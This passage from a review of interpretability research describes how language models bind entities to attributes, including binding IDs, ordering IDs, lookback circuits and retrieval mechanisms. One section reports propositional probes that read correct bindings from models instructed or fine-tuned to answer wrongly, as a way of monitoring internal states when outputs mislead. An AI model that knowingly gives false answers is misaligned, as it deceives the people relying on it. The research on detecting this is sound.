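*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a complete removal gives only one measurement, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that responds in proportion to the change in its input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by checking which other components become important after the main circuit is removed.

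Models don't always have such backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits identified for animacy in four models and found no strong compact replacement, though a larger, more diffuse backup is still possible.

### Three explanations of the mismatch

A fact's trace is a poor guide to editing it. One explanation, which Hase and colleagues favour, is that tracing measures where information is present in the activations, not which weights store it.

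The distinction between presence and storage also fits how traces change with the prompt. Benz and colleagues found different peaks for different wordings of the same fact. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traces in GPT-J peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of rules, but in layers 13 to 15 for specific instances. However, the distinction doesn't explain why edits work at almost every layer.

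Overriding explains why edits can work at many layers, because a strong enough edit can outweigh the old answer wherever it is stored. This would account for ROME's high scores across GPT-J's layers and for the success of random heads in the truthfulness experiment. It could also explain why some edited models still give the old answer to a multiple-choice question, since the edit may have left the stored fact intact. Hase and colleagues still find it puzzling that new information can enter at so many depths, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

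Redundant storage is the most natural explanation for the alternative paths, and for self-repair in which another component really takes over. It explains editing less well, because an edit to a single layer usually succeeds, even though any independent copies of the fact elsewhere should still supply the old answer. Redundant storage could therefore account for editing only if the edit also overrode the other copies.

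Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit may work by changing a necessary step in processing the subject, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. This would explain the editing results without requiring several copies of the fact.

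## How models label which attribute belongs to which entity

In the entity binding prompt about Alice and Bob, the model computes one vector at "Bob" and another several tokens later at "Thailand". Something in these vectors has to mark "Thailand", and not "France", as belonging to "Bob".

The model could simply copy Bob's name into the vector at "Thailand". Feng and Steinhardt propose instead that it gives both vectors the same abstract label, which they call a binding ID:

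1. Alice and France share label 0, and Bob and Thailand share label 1.
2. The vector at each of these words combines the word's content with its label.
3. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the attribute that has Bob's label.

The labels don't depend on the words. If another prompt began with Carol and Italy, these two would also have label 0.

### Three tests of the hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B. They first replaced the vectors at one country's name with those from the same position in another prompt. If the vector at "Italy" contained Carol's name, moving it into the prompt about Alice would leave Alice without a country. If it contained only Italy and label 0, the model should answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. The results fit the second prediction. When they replaced the vectors for both a person and that person's country,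 the model answered correctly about the new person, and its predictions for the old one were close to uniform.

In a second test, Feng and Steinhardt checked whether the model pairs words by their position in the text. LLaMA's attention heads apply position information when they compare two tokens, by rotating the vectors they compare through an angle that depends on position. Because this information isn't added to the residual stream, they could change a token's apparent position without changing its vector there. They shifted the apparent positions of the two people's names in small steps until the names had exchanged places. If position determined the pairing, the model's answers would have swapped too, but they hardly changed.

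Moving a country to a later position made it slightly more likely as an answer, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards recent words and correct for it by subtracting each country's median score before comparing answers.

The third test changed the labels themselves. It relies on a more specific hypothesis, that the model adds the label to the content:

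- attribute activation = f(a) + b_A(k)
- entity activation = f(e) + b_E(k)

Here f(a) and f(e) represent the content of the attribute and the entity, and k is the label's number. Each label has one vector for attributes, b_A(k), and another for entities, b_E(k).

The experimenters couldn't isolate b_A(0) or b_A(1), but they could estimate the difference between them. They used 500 samples with varying countries and subtracted the average vector at the first country from the average at the second. The content of the countries should cancel out, leaving b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to the vector at "France" gives

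f(France) + b_A(0) + b_A(1) − b_A(0) = f(France) + b_A(1)

France now has Bob's label. Subtracting the same difference from the vector at "Thailand" gives Thailand Alice's label. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text:

| Labels swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
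| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had no effect, and accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00. The scores near zero are the strongest evidence here, because an intervention that only destroyed the binding would reduce accuracy to about 0.5, the chance level for two countries. With these swaps, the model gave the other country almost every time, and swapping both sets of labels restored the original answers.

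The swapped bindings also affect later steps of reasoning. In a harder task, the prompt also includes the fact that the person living in Paris likes tan, and the model has to name the colour Elizabeth likes. To do this, it has to go from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, and then to tan. LLaMA 65B answered 73% to 79% of these questions correctly. Accuracy fell to between 24% and 28% when Feng and Steinhardt swapped one set of labels, and returned to between 71% and 77% when they swapped both.

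### A continuous space of labels

Labels 0 and 1 seem to belong to a continuous subspace in which the model can use any two points that it can distinguish. In LLaMA 13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two pairs' labels, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new labels, made by mixing the difference vectors from prompts with three pairs. The model still mixed up the pairs when the new labels were close together, but it answered correctly when they were far enough apart, even if they lay well outside the range of the original labels.

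Labels also transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in prompts with three people and three countries, and replaced them with labels from the same task or from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with labels from the same task, 0.80 with labels from sentences about people's favourite foods, and 0.71 with labels from sentences about coloured shapes. With no replacement or random labels, accuracy was about 0.30, close to the 0.33 expected by chance.

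Labels from another source task, with sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", gave an accuracy of 0.87. All four names are in the same sentence, so the labels can't just mark which sentence a name belongs to. Labels from a task with whole biographies as attributes transferred poorly, with an accuracy of 0.47. This result is less informative, because an attribute that covers many tokens doesn't have a single vector to relabel.

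The interventions worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models, and Feng and Steinhardt report binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they studied. They found an exception in a multiple-choice test of Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model with further training on instructions. The prompt listed two answer options, such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", before a film review, and the model had to give the letter that matched the review.

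Feng and Steinhardt made a second prompt with the letters swapped. From one prompt into the other, they copied only the vectors at two tokens, "ative" (the end of "Negative") and the space after it. This was almost enough to switch the model's answers, although both tokens were the same in the two prompts. The binding ID hypothesis predicts that copying these vectors would make no difference, because they would contain only "Negative" and an order-based label. The vectors must therefore have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. A model can thus copy one item into the other's vector, even though it mostly uses labels in the other tasks.

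### Order without position

The experiments with LLaMA show that labels can be swapped, but they don't show what a label represents. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that a label largely records order. Their prompts list seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. The model then has to complete "Box Z contains the".

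Dai and colleagues collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly at layer 8, the vectors lined up along one of these directions in the order the text introduced the boxes. The researchers call a box's place in this order its ordering ID.

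Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. In one example, the first step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and the second changed it to "map". The third left it at "map", and the fourth skipped an object and gave "string". They explain that each ordering ID covers a range of values, so a fixed step may stay within one range or jump over the next. Across many prompts, the logit of each object peaked at roughly the expected number of steps.

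A label for order is compatible with the position test, in which moving Alice and Bob past each other left the answers unchanged. The model can record the order of introduction while it processes the list, and store it in each item's vector. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent positions of vectors that the model had already computed, which would not have altered any order already stored in them.

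Dai and colleagues also tested directly whether the ordering direction tracks order or token position. They put filler text of various lengths, such as "I will find out that", at the start of the prompt, which moved every box to a later position but kept the order the same. The value along the ordering direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. In another test, they added repeated copies of a fixed statement so that boxes with different ordering IDs had the same token position, and the direction still separated the boxes.

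An ordering ID doesn't by itself establish that two items belong together. Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with no object in any box. The ordering IDs of corresponding objects and boxes, such as the first object and the first box, were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before.

Order alone also can't give the right pairs when one box contains several objects. With seven objects in three boxes, for example, the fourth object might be in the second box. Related items were still closer along the ordering direction than arbitrary ones, so values along that direction seem to adjust partly to the pairing. Dai and colleagues can't say how this happens, because they studied only the vectors in the question, not those in the list. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes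 other analyses that found that order labels form at the entities' tokens in intermediate layers and later move to the last token.

The model may use more than the binding ID to retrieve an answer. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that some attention heads compare binding IDs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identified separate subspaces for order and for the entity's identity in the vectors that attention heads compare, so the heads could match on either.

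### A grid for several relations

One label per pair isn't enough when a text gives several facts about each person. Suppose Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. If Austin and Berlin had only Jose's label, the labels wouldn't show which city he comes from. Feng and Steinhardt tested statements with three parts, such as a name, a country and a hobby, but they kept one part the same within each prompt.

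Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that attributes have two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. Each combination is a cell in a grid:

| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Partial least squares regression revealed this grid in the layer 15 vectors at the attributes' tokens in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The method looks for the few directions in the vectors that best predict known values, in this case the entity and relation indices. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Plotted along the top two, the attributes formed a rough grid, with one direction separating entities and the other separating relations.

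The regression shows only that the indices can be decoded, so Dai and colleagues also intervened on the vectors. They asked questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which don't name the relation. The model has to take relation 2 from "Perm" and entity 2 from "Jose", then find the attribute in that cell, Berlin.

They moved the vectors of attributes such as "Berlin" towards 10,000 points spread over the grid. Each attribute had its highest logit when its vector was in its own cell, and the logit fell smoothly as the vector moved away. Shifting the relation index of the example in the question lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing vectors along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in a random subspace had little or no effect.

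Several checks suggest that the grid doesn't come from a repetitive text format. Dai and colleagues changed the order of the relations in the descriptions of the second and third people, but not the first. Directions learned from the reordered prompts explained about 80% of the variation in the original indices, and vice versa. The relation index therefore mostly follows the order in which the text first introduces the relations, even if that order later changes. In 13 formats with different combinations of relations, the directions explained about 95% of the variation.

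But a relation's index in the grid reflects its meaning as well as its place in a sequence. When a text described two jobs that Bob does and two that Bob dislikes, the attributes for similar relations had similar vectors in this subspace.

The location of the grid also depends on the subject matter. Directions learned from one kind of text often predicted the indices poorly in another. Predictions improved when Dai and colleagues added the average difference between the two kinds of text, but they calculated this difference separately for each cell. The correction therefore already contained information about the indices, so some improvement was likely.

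Most of the tests used synthetic text, including stories written by GPT-4o-mini. In a dataset of real documents, the indices were recognizable when a passage resembled the examples used to find the grid. Other kinds of text may need more indices. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) proposes an index for the discourse space in which an attribute is valid, which may not be the real world.

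### Reading bindings with propositional probes

If labels show which words belong together, researchers can use them to read a model's representation of a text without asking the model a question. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used probes to do this in Tulu-2-13B, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. For each text, the probes output six propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

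The method first finds the words and then pairs them. Separate probes for names, countries, jobs and foods check each token's vector and return either one of the known values or nothing. For each attribute they find, the method selects the name whose vector has the most similar label. To measure this similarity, it needs to know which directions carry the labels. Feng and colleagues found them as follows:

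1. They took a prompt with two pairs and moved all the labels to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess.
2. They added a small vector x to one entity and a small vector y to its attribute, and subtracted the same vectors from the other pair.
3. They defined the binding strength F(x, y) as the average probability of the right answer. With no added vectors, it is 0.5, and it rises when x and y work together as a matching label.
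4. They computed how the effect of x on F changes with y. These second derivatives form a matrix H, which shows which pairs of directions create a binding.
5. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions with the largest effects in H, and kept the top 50 out of 5,120.

If U contains these directions and S their strengths, the similarity between the vectors z₁ and z₂ is

d(z₁, z₂) = z₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ z₂

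Swapping two entities' vectors within these 50 dimensions swapped their attributes in the model's answers. This also worked for a third entity, although the procedure had used only prompts with two entities. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns the directions carrying a chosen variable, found a subspace where swapping worked for the first and second entities but not for the second and third.

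Feng and colleagues trained the word probes on simple template sentences, then tested the whole method on short stories and Spanish translations. One of their scores is the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct propositions divided by the number of different propositions in the probe's output and the true set together. If five of the six propositions are right, the two sets contain seven different propositions, and the score is 5/7, or 0.71. Finding all the words but pairing only half of them correctly gives 3/9, or 0.33. They compared the probes with questions put to the model:

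| Text | Questions | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories after the instruction "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes are less reliable than these averages suggest. They got all six propositions right for only 55% of the ordinary short stories, compared with 93% for questions. In the last row, the probes got all six right 9% of the time.

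The last two rows show that a model can represent the right bindings and still give wrong answers. This is less surprising for the instruction to answer the opposite, because the model needs the right answer to avoid it. The Spanish result is stronger evidence because the probes still recovered most of the true bindings after Feng and colleagues had changed the model's weights to make it answer wrongly.

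They also tested gender stereotypes, with texts that imply a CEO is female and a nurse is male. The probes were less biased than the model's answers, but still did better when the text matched the stereotype. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect both the binding and how the model later uses it to answer. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the entity index gave the right pairing in 95% of stereotypical texts and 94% of the others. They used newer models and compared their results with the figures reported for Tulu-2-13B, so the improvement may not come only from the method.

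With more than two people, the similarity measure was too noisy to separate the second person clearly from the third. Feng and colleagues also found that their subspace partly tracks the relative order of words, as expected from the work on ordering IDs.

### Bindings that the model doesn't use

A probe may also recover a binding from a place that the model does not use when it answers. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the vectors in Bob's sentence contain both Bob's trait and Alice's. Probes can read the two traits in largely unrelated directions, which the paper calls the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

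They tested which slot the model uses by swapping the traits of two people in the list. Patching in the vectors from those people's own sentences changed the model's answer about which character was tall. Patching the sentences about the people listed next, where the prior-entity slot held the same information, had no effect. The prior-entity slot does influence other answers, such as who came after Alice in the list, and it helps the model detect that two neighbouring characters have opposite traits.

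The limits of this slot may explain why models struggle to bind one word to two people and their different actions. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and asked for completions such as what Bob prepares. At "food", the model has to bind the word to both Alice preparing and Bob consuming. Qwen3-32B performed barely above chance, and several much larger models often answered wrongly. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

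Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered the combined sentences correctly. They may be able to use two bindings at one token or avoid the problem in some other way, but Bogdan and Lindsey couldn't examine the models' activations to find out which.

### How training produces labels

Binding IDs might depend on the transformer's design or on the data it learns from. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested both by training small models from scratch. Each prompt contained two pairs and a question, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a model couldn't learn that one token usually goes with another.

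To test for labels, researchers averaged the final-token vectors separately for questions about the first pair and questions about the second. They then subtracted one average and added the other in new prompts about different entities. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the model then gives the other entity's attribute.

The flip rate was 100% in a 12-layer transformer when any token could be an entity or an attribute. The rate fell as Li and Webb restricted more tokens to one role during training, reaching 44% when every token had a fixed role. It was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies. Five tokens allow at most 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 800 different prompts, so a model could memorize many of the answers.

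The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb also trained a network made only of MLP layers, which received all five tokens at once, and its flip rate was also 100%. Varied data can therefore produce labels without attention, although Li and Webb don't know how the MLP network computes them.

Labels can also develop after a model has learned to give the right answers. In a related task, models had to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%. Its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A two-layer model learned more slowly, but its flip rate was already 96% when it reached the same accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the simpler statistical solution that the larger one learned first.

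In the binding task, every prompt had exactly five tokens, and the first pair always occupied the first two positions, so the experiment can't distinguish a label for order from one for position. Tests with filler words did distinguish them in Llama2-7B. The experiment also doesn't show how closely large models follow the same pattern. In Feng and Steinhardt's prompts, people were always entities and countries always attributes, yet LLaMA 30B responded to label swaps almost every time. That model was trained on ordinary text, in which words appear in many more roles and combinations.

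## How the bound answer is retrieved

Labels such as binding IDs and ordering IDs mark which words in a prompt belong together. When a question arrives, the model still has to find the right word and copy it to the last token. Attention heads do the copying. Each head computes three kinds of vector:

- a query, from the token that receives the information;
- a key, from each token the head could read;
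- a value, from each of those tokens, which is what the head copies.

The attention a token gets is proportional to exp(q · k / √d), where q is the query, k is that token's key and d is the number of entries in each. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head attends by changing the later head's query or keys. It can also change what the later head copies by changing that head's values.

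### A circuit for seven boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced these connections in Llama-7B. Each prompt places seven objects in seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". The statements name the object before the box and the ending names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding a matching phrase and continuing it. Llama-7B got 66% of the answers right, compared with 14% by chance.

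They searched for the circuit with path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. The replacement came from a prompt with random boxes and objects. They began with the heads that most directly affected the answer, then looked for the heads that fed those, and so on. After they removed heads that contributed little, 72 remained in four groups:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they pass on |
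|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | 5 | Box label in the list | Information about the clause, through the Position Detectors' values |
| Position Detector | 20 | Box label in the question | The object's position, through the Position Transmitters' values |
| Position Transmitter | 7 | Last token | The object's position, through the Value Fetchers' queries |
| Value Fetcher | 40 | Last token | The object itself, to the output |

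The total includes a few heads more than once because they act at more than one token. The Value Fetchers copy "apple" from its own place in the list, not from the box label.

Prakash and colleagues used counterfactual prompts to find out what the heads carry. In one example, the original prompt puts a document, a pot and a cross in three boxes and asks about the first. The counterfactual prompt puts a book, a cup and a computer in other boxes and asks about the third. Copying a head's output from the counterfactual run into the original run should produce "computer" if the head carries the object, and "cross" if it carries the position. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters carried the position. The tests did not show what the Structure Readers carry, so their name is based on where they attend.

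The next test was whether the circuit works alone. They replaced the outputs of all other heads with average values and kept every MLP layer. They did the same in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, using the heads they had found in the original:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
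| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The fine-tuned models therefore reuse the circuit, although the arithmetic models need other heads for their full accuracy. A separate search in Goat found a circuit of 175 heads, which included 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit.

A circuit can match the full model's accuracy without being complete. Removing the Value Fetchers reduced the circuit's accuracy to 0%, but the full model still scored 19% without them, so heads outside the circuit can do part of the same job. Llama-7B scored 77% with only the heads in Goat's circuit active, which is higher than with all its heads active. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the removed heads make the right answer less likely. If so, a circuit could match the full model partly because the helpful and harmful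 heads it leaves out offset each other.

Fine-tuning Llama on arithmetic improved its performance on the box task. To find the step responsible, researchers copied the Value Fetchers' outputs from the fine-tuned models, Goat and FLoat, into Llama on the same prompt. Llama became as accurate as the fine-tuned model. Copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also helped considerably. Because the Value Fetchers' outputs already contain the answer, copying them also brings over improvements from earlier steps. The gain from the Position Transmitters is better evidence that fine-tuning improved the position information itself.

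### Pointers, addresses and payloads

The circuit shows which heads take part, but not how a position leads to an object. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a general pattern for this step, which they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information, such as a person's ordering ID, to two places:

- One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token that also holds information the model may need, the payload. The head computes its key from the address and its value from the payload.
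- The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. The head computes its query from the pointer.

When the query matches the key, the head copies the payload to the later token. The two copies used to form the query and key don't have to be identical, as long as the query and key have a high dot product. This suits a model that reads from left to right, because it can store payloads under addresses before it has seen the question.

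They studied lookbacks in short stories about beliefs. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The prompt's instructions say that characters know only what they did or could observe, so the right answer for Bob and the cup would be "unknown". According to their account, the model answers "beer" as follows:

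1. It gives each person, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
2. At "beer", it stores the IDs of Bob and the bottle as an address. The payload is beer's own ID, "first drink".
3. The question brings the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the last token, where they form a pointer.
4. In the binding lookback, this pointer matches the address at "beer" and retrieves "first drink".
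5. In the answer lookback, "first drink" becomes the new pointer. It matches the same ID at "beer" and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues tested each step in the 80-layer model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 pairs of stories. In the test of the answer lookback, the right answer for the original story was "coffee", the second drink. The counterfactual story had new drinks, and its right answer was "tea", the first drink. Copying the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the vector held the finished answer. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. "Beer" wasn't the right answer for either story, so the vector at those layers must have carried a pointer to the first drink.

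The test of the binding lookback used a counterfactual story with the same two sentences in reverse order. Each drink's vector was replaced with the vector of the same drink in the reordered story, where the two drinks had swapped places. In layers 33 to 38, this switched the answer to the other drink, as expected if the drinks' vectors contain addresses and payloads based on order.

Swapping the ordering information at the people and containers also switched the answer in layers 20 to 34, but only when the experimenters held the drinks' vectors fixed. The account predicts this too, because the pointer and the address come from the same source. If both change, they still match and the answer stays the same.

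Some stories also state that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he knows about the coffee. In layers 10 to 23, copying the vectors of the sentences about who can observe whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the vectors of the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither worked alone, but copying both did. This fits the idea that a pointer in the question has to match an address in the earlier sentences. The experiments couldn't establish what the payload is, though it may be the observed person's ordering ID.

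The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. A more varied set of stories gave similar results in Llama-3-70B, but the information lay in different activation directions. Most of the tests had only two drinks, so when an intervention changed the model's original answer, the story contained only one other drink it could name.

### Selecting one fact among four

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) avoided this problem by using four facts. In a list that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", the last token's vector depends on whom the question is about. Zhou measured how this vector changes between questions about the first and second facts, and averaged the change over many lists. If the model refers to facts by their order, adding this average to the last token's vector for a question about Petra in a new list should make the model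 answer "amaranth".

Over all twelve changes from one fact to another, Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted answer in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. Replacing the vector with the new list's own vector for the other question worked in 91.9% of cases, so Llama's low score may mean that it has other ways of finding a fact.

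This order is the order of the facts rather than the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. For questions like the one about Carol, the last token's vector was closer to the average vector for the fact's place than to the average vector for the name's place in at least 96% of cases in each of the three models.

Zhou also found that the vectors for later facts lie closer together than those for earlier ones, which makes them easier to confuse. In an idealized model, the vector for a fact has a nearest neighbour at distance D and random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. An error is likely when the noise moves the vector more than halfway to the neighbour. The chance of this is about 2% if D is 4σ and 16% if D is 2σ. Other nearby facts can raise the error rate.

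### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Confusion between neighbours becomes a serious problem in longer lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models then supplement order with two other ways of finding the answer. Their test used the prompt about Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim, who love ale, jam, pie and tea in that order, with a question about Tim. They copied in the last token's vector from a counterfactual prompt in which Ann is second and loves pie, with a question about Ann. Each mechanism predicts a different answer:

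- The **positional mechanism** uses the place of the clause in the list (second) and gives "jam".
- The **lexical mechanism** uses the word in the question (Ann) and gives "ale".
- The **reflexive mechanism** uses a pointer to the counterfactual answer itself and gives "pie".

A pointer from a word to itself is useful when the question gives the later word and asks for the earlier one, as in "Who loves tea?" The lexical mechanism would need the vector at "Tim" to contain "tea" as an address, but attention can't carry information backwards from "tea" to "Tim". The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" forwards to "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer there from the earlier "tea", then to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find "Tim".

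This route requires tokens in the question to attend to the list, and blocking attention confirmed that they do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B what was in a certain box, after a list that named the object before the box. Accuracy fell to 6% when they stopped the box's label in the question from attending to the same label and the token after it in the list. When they asked which box an object was in, the lexical mechanism could use the object's name in the question. Accuracy was still 90% after they blocked that name from attending to any of the objects or boxes in the list.

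A further experiment tested whether the last token carries a pointer or the finished answer. It changed the counterfactual answer to a word that wasn't in the original prompt, such as "cod". Just before retrieval, copying the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had no match in the original prompt. One layer later, the same patch did produce "cod", which shows that the model could give an answer that wasn't in its prompt and that the earlier vector didn't yet contain it.

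### Why position fails in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran two binding tasks on all nine models and ten tasks on two of them. With 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the answers for the middle groups. Many other answers came from groups close to the predicted position, so the model still encoded the approximate position.

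The other mechanism that took over depended on the answer's position in its group. The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first, as in "Who loves tea?", but the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last. Padding shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text.

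Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ is a quadratic function of i_P/n, where n is the number of groups. 1{i = i_L} is 1 for the group i_L and 0 for all others. The weights w are learned, and those for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms depend on the group.

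This example uses invented weights of 20 for w_pos and 5 for the lexical mechanism, and leaves out the reflexive term. Near the start of the list, σ might be 0.5. The positional mechanism then adds about 16.0 to the group it points to and 2.2 to the next, so it outweighs a lexical mechanism that points to a different group. In the middle, where σ might be 3, it adds only 2.7 to its own group and 2.5 to the next, so the lexical mechanism outweighs it. In an ordinary prompt, both mechanisms point to the same group. Even in the middle of the list, that group then scores 7.7 and its neighbour 2.5, so the model can answer correctly although the positional signal is imprecise.

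To fit the formula, they averaged Gemma-2-2B's output over 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. They fitted it to 70% of these averages and tested it on half of the rest. The table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual distributions over the 20 candidates, where 1 means identical:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
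|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| All three, but with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All candidates equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A purely positional account with an exact position does worse than treating all candidates as equally likely, because it assigns all the probability to a group that the model often doesn't choose. The full formula's average of 0.95 is the 95% agreement that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report. It measures how well the formula matches averaged outputs after interventions, not how often it predicts the answer to a single prompt. Scores on another task and in Qwen2.5-7B were between 0.92 and 0.95.

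They also put filler sentences between the groups to make the text more natural. The pattern in Gemma-2-2B changed little even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these two changes together may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

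### The mix depends on the architecture

All nine of these models encode position by rotating queries and keys in every layer, as the original LLaMA does. Many newer models are hybrids, which vary this between layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the test on 22 models, including nine hybrids, with 29 variants of the ten tasks. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in every standard model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

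These models also differ in their training, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three 665-million-parameter designs trained the same way. The ratio was 0.30 for the standard design and 0.40 when half of the layers could read only nearby tokens. It fell to 0.14 when the other layers, which can read the whole text, also had no position encoding. Further training on longer texts left a similar gap. This is good evidence that position encoding affects the mix of mechanisms, but it isn't the only factor, since even the standard design relied mostly on the lexical mechanism in the one task they used here.

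The mix also seems to affect which tasks models do well. The design without position encoding in its long-range layers was better than the standard one at finding several relevant items in a long text, but worse at telling similar keys apart.

Zhou's results don't follow the same division. Adding a vector for order worked more often in Gemma-3-4B, a hybrid, than in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the standard design. Zhou used four facts instead of 20 groups, and measured whether a change of order can redirect the answer, not which mechanism determines the answer when the mechanisms conflict.

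### How many bindings a model can recall

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* reports how recall falls as the number of bindings grows. The researchers gave models K pairs of entities and tasks, then asked for the task of one entity. They defined capacity, K₅₀, as the number of pairs at which recall is halfway between its level with one pair and chance. If a model recalls a single pair 96% of the time and chance is 4%, its K₅₀ is the number of pairs at which recall falls to 50%.

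They measured full recall curves for 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Capacity grew roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

K₅₀ = c · N^0.82

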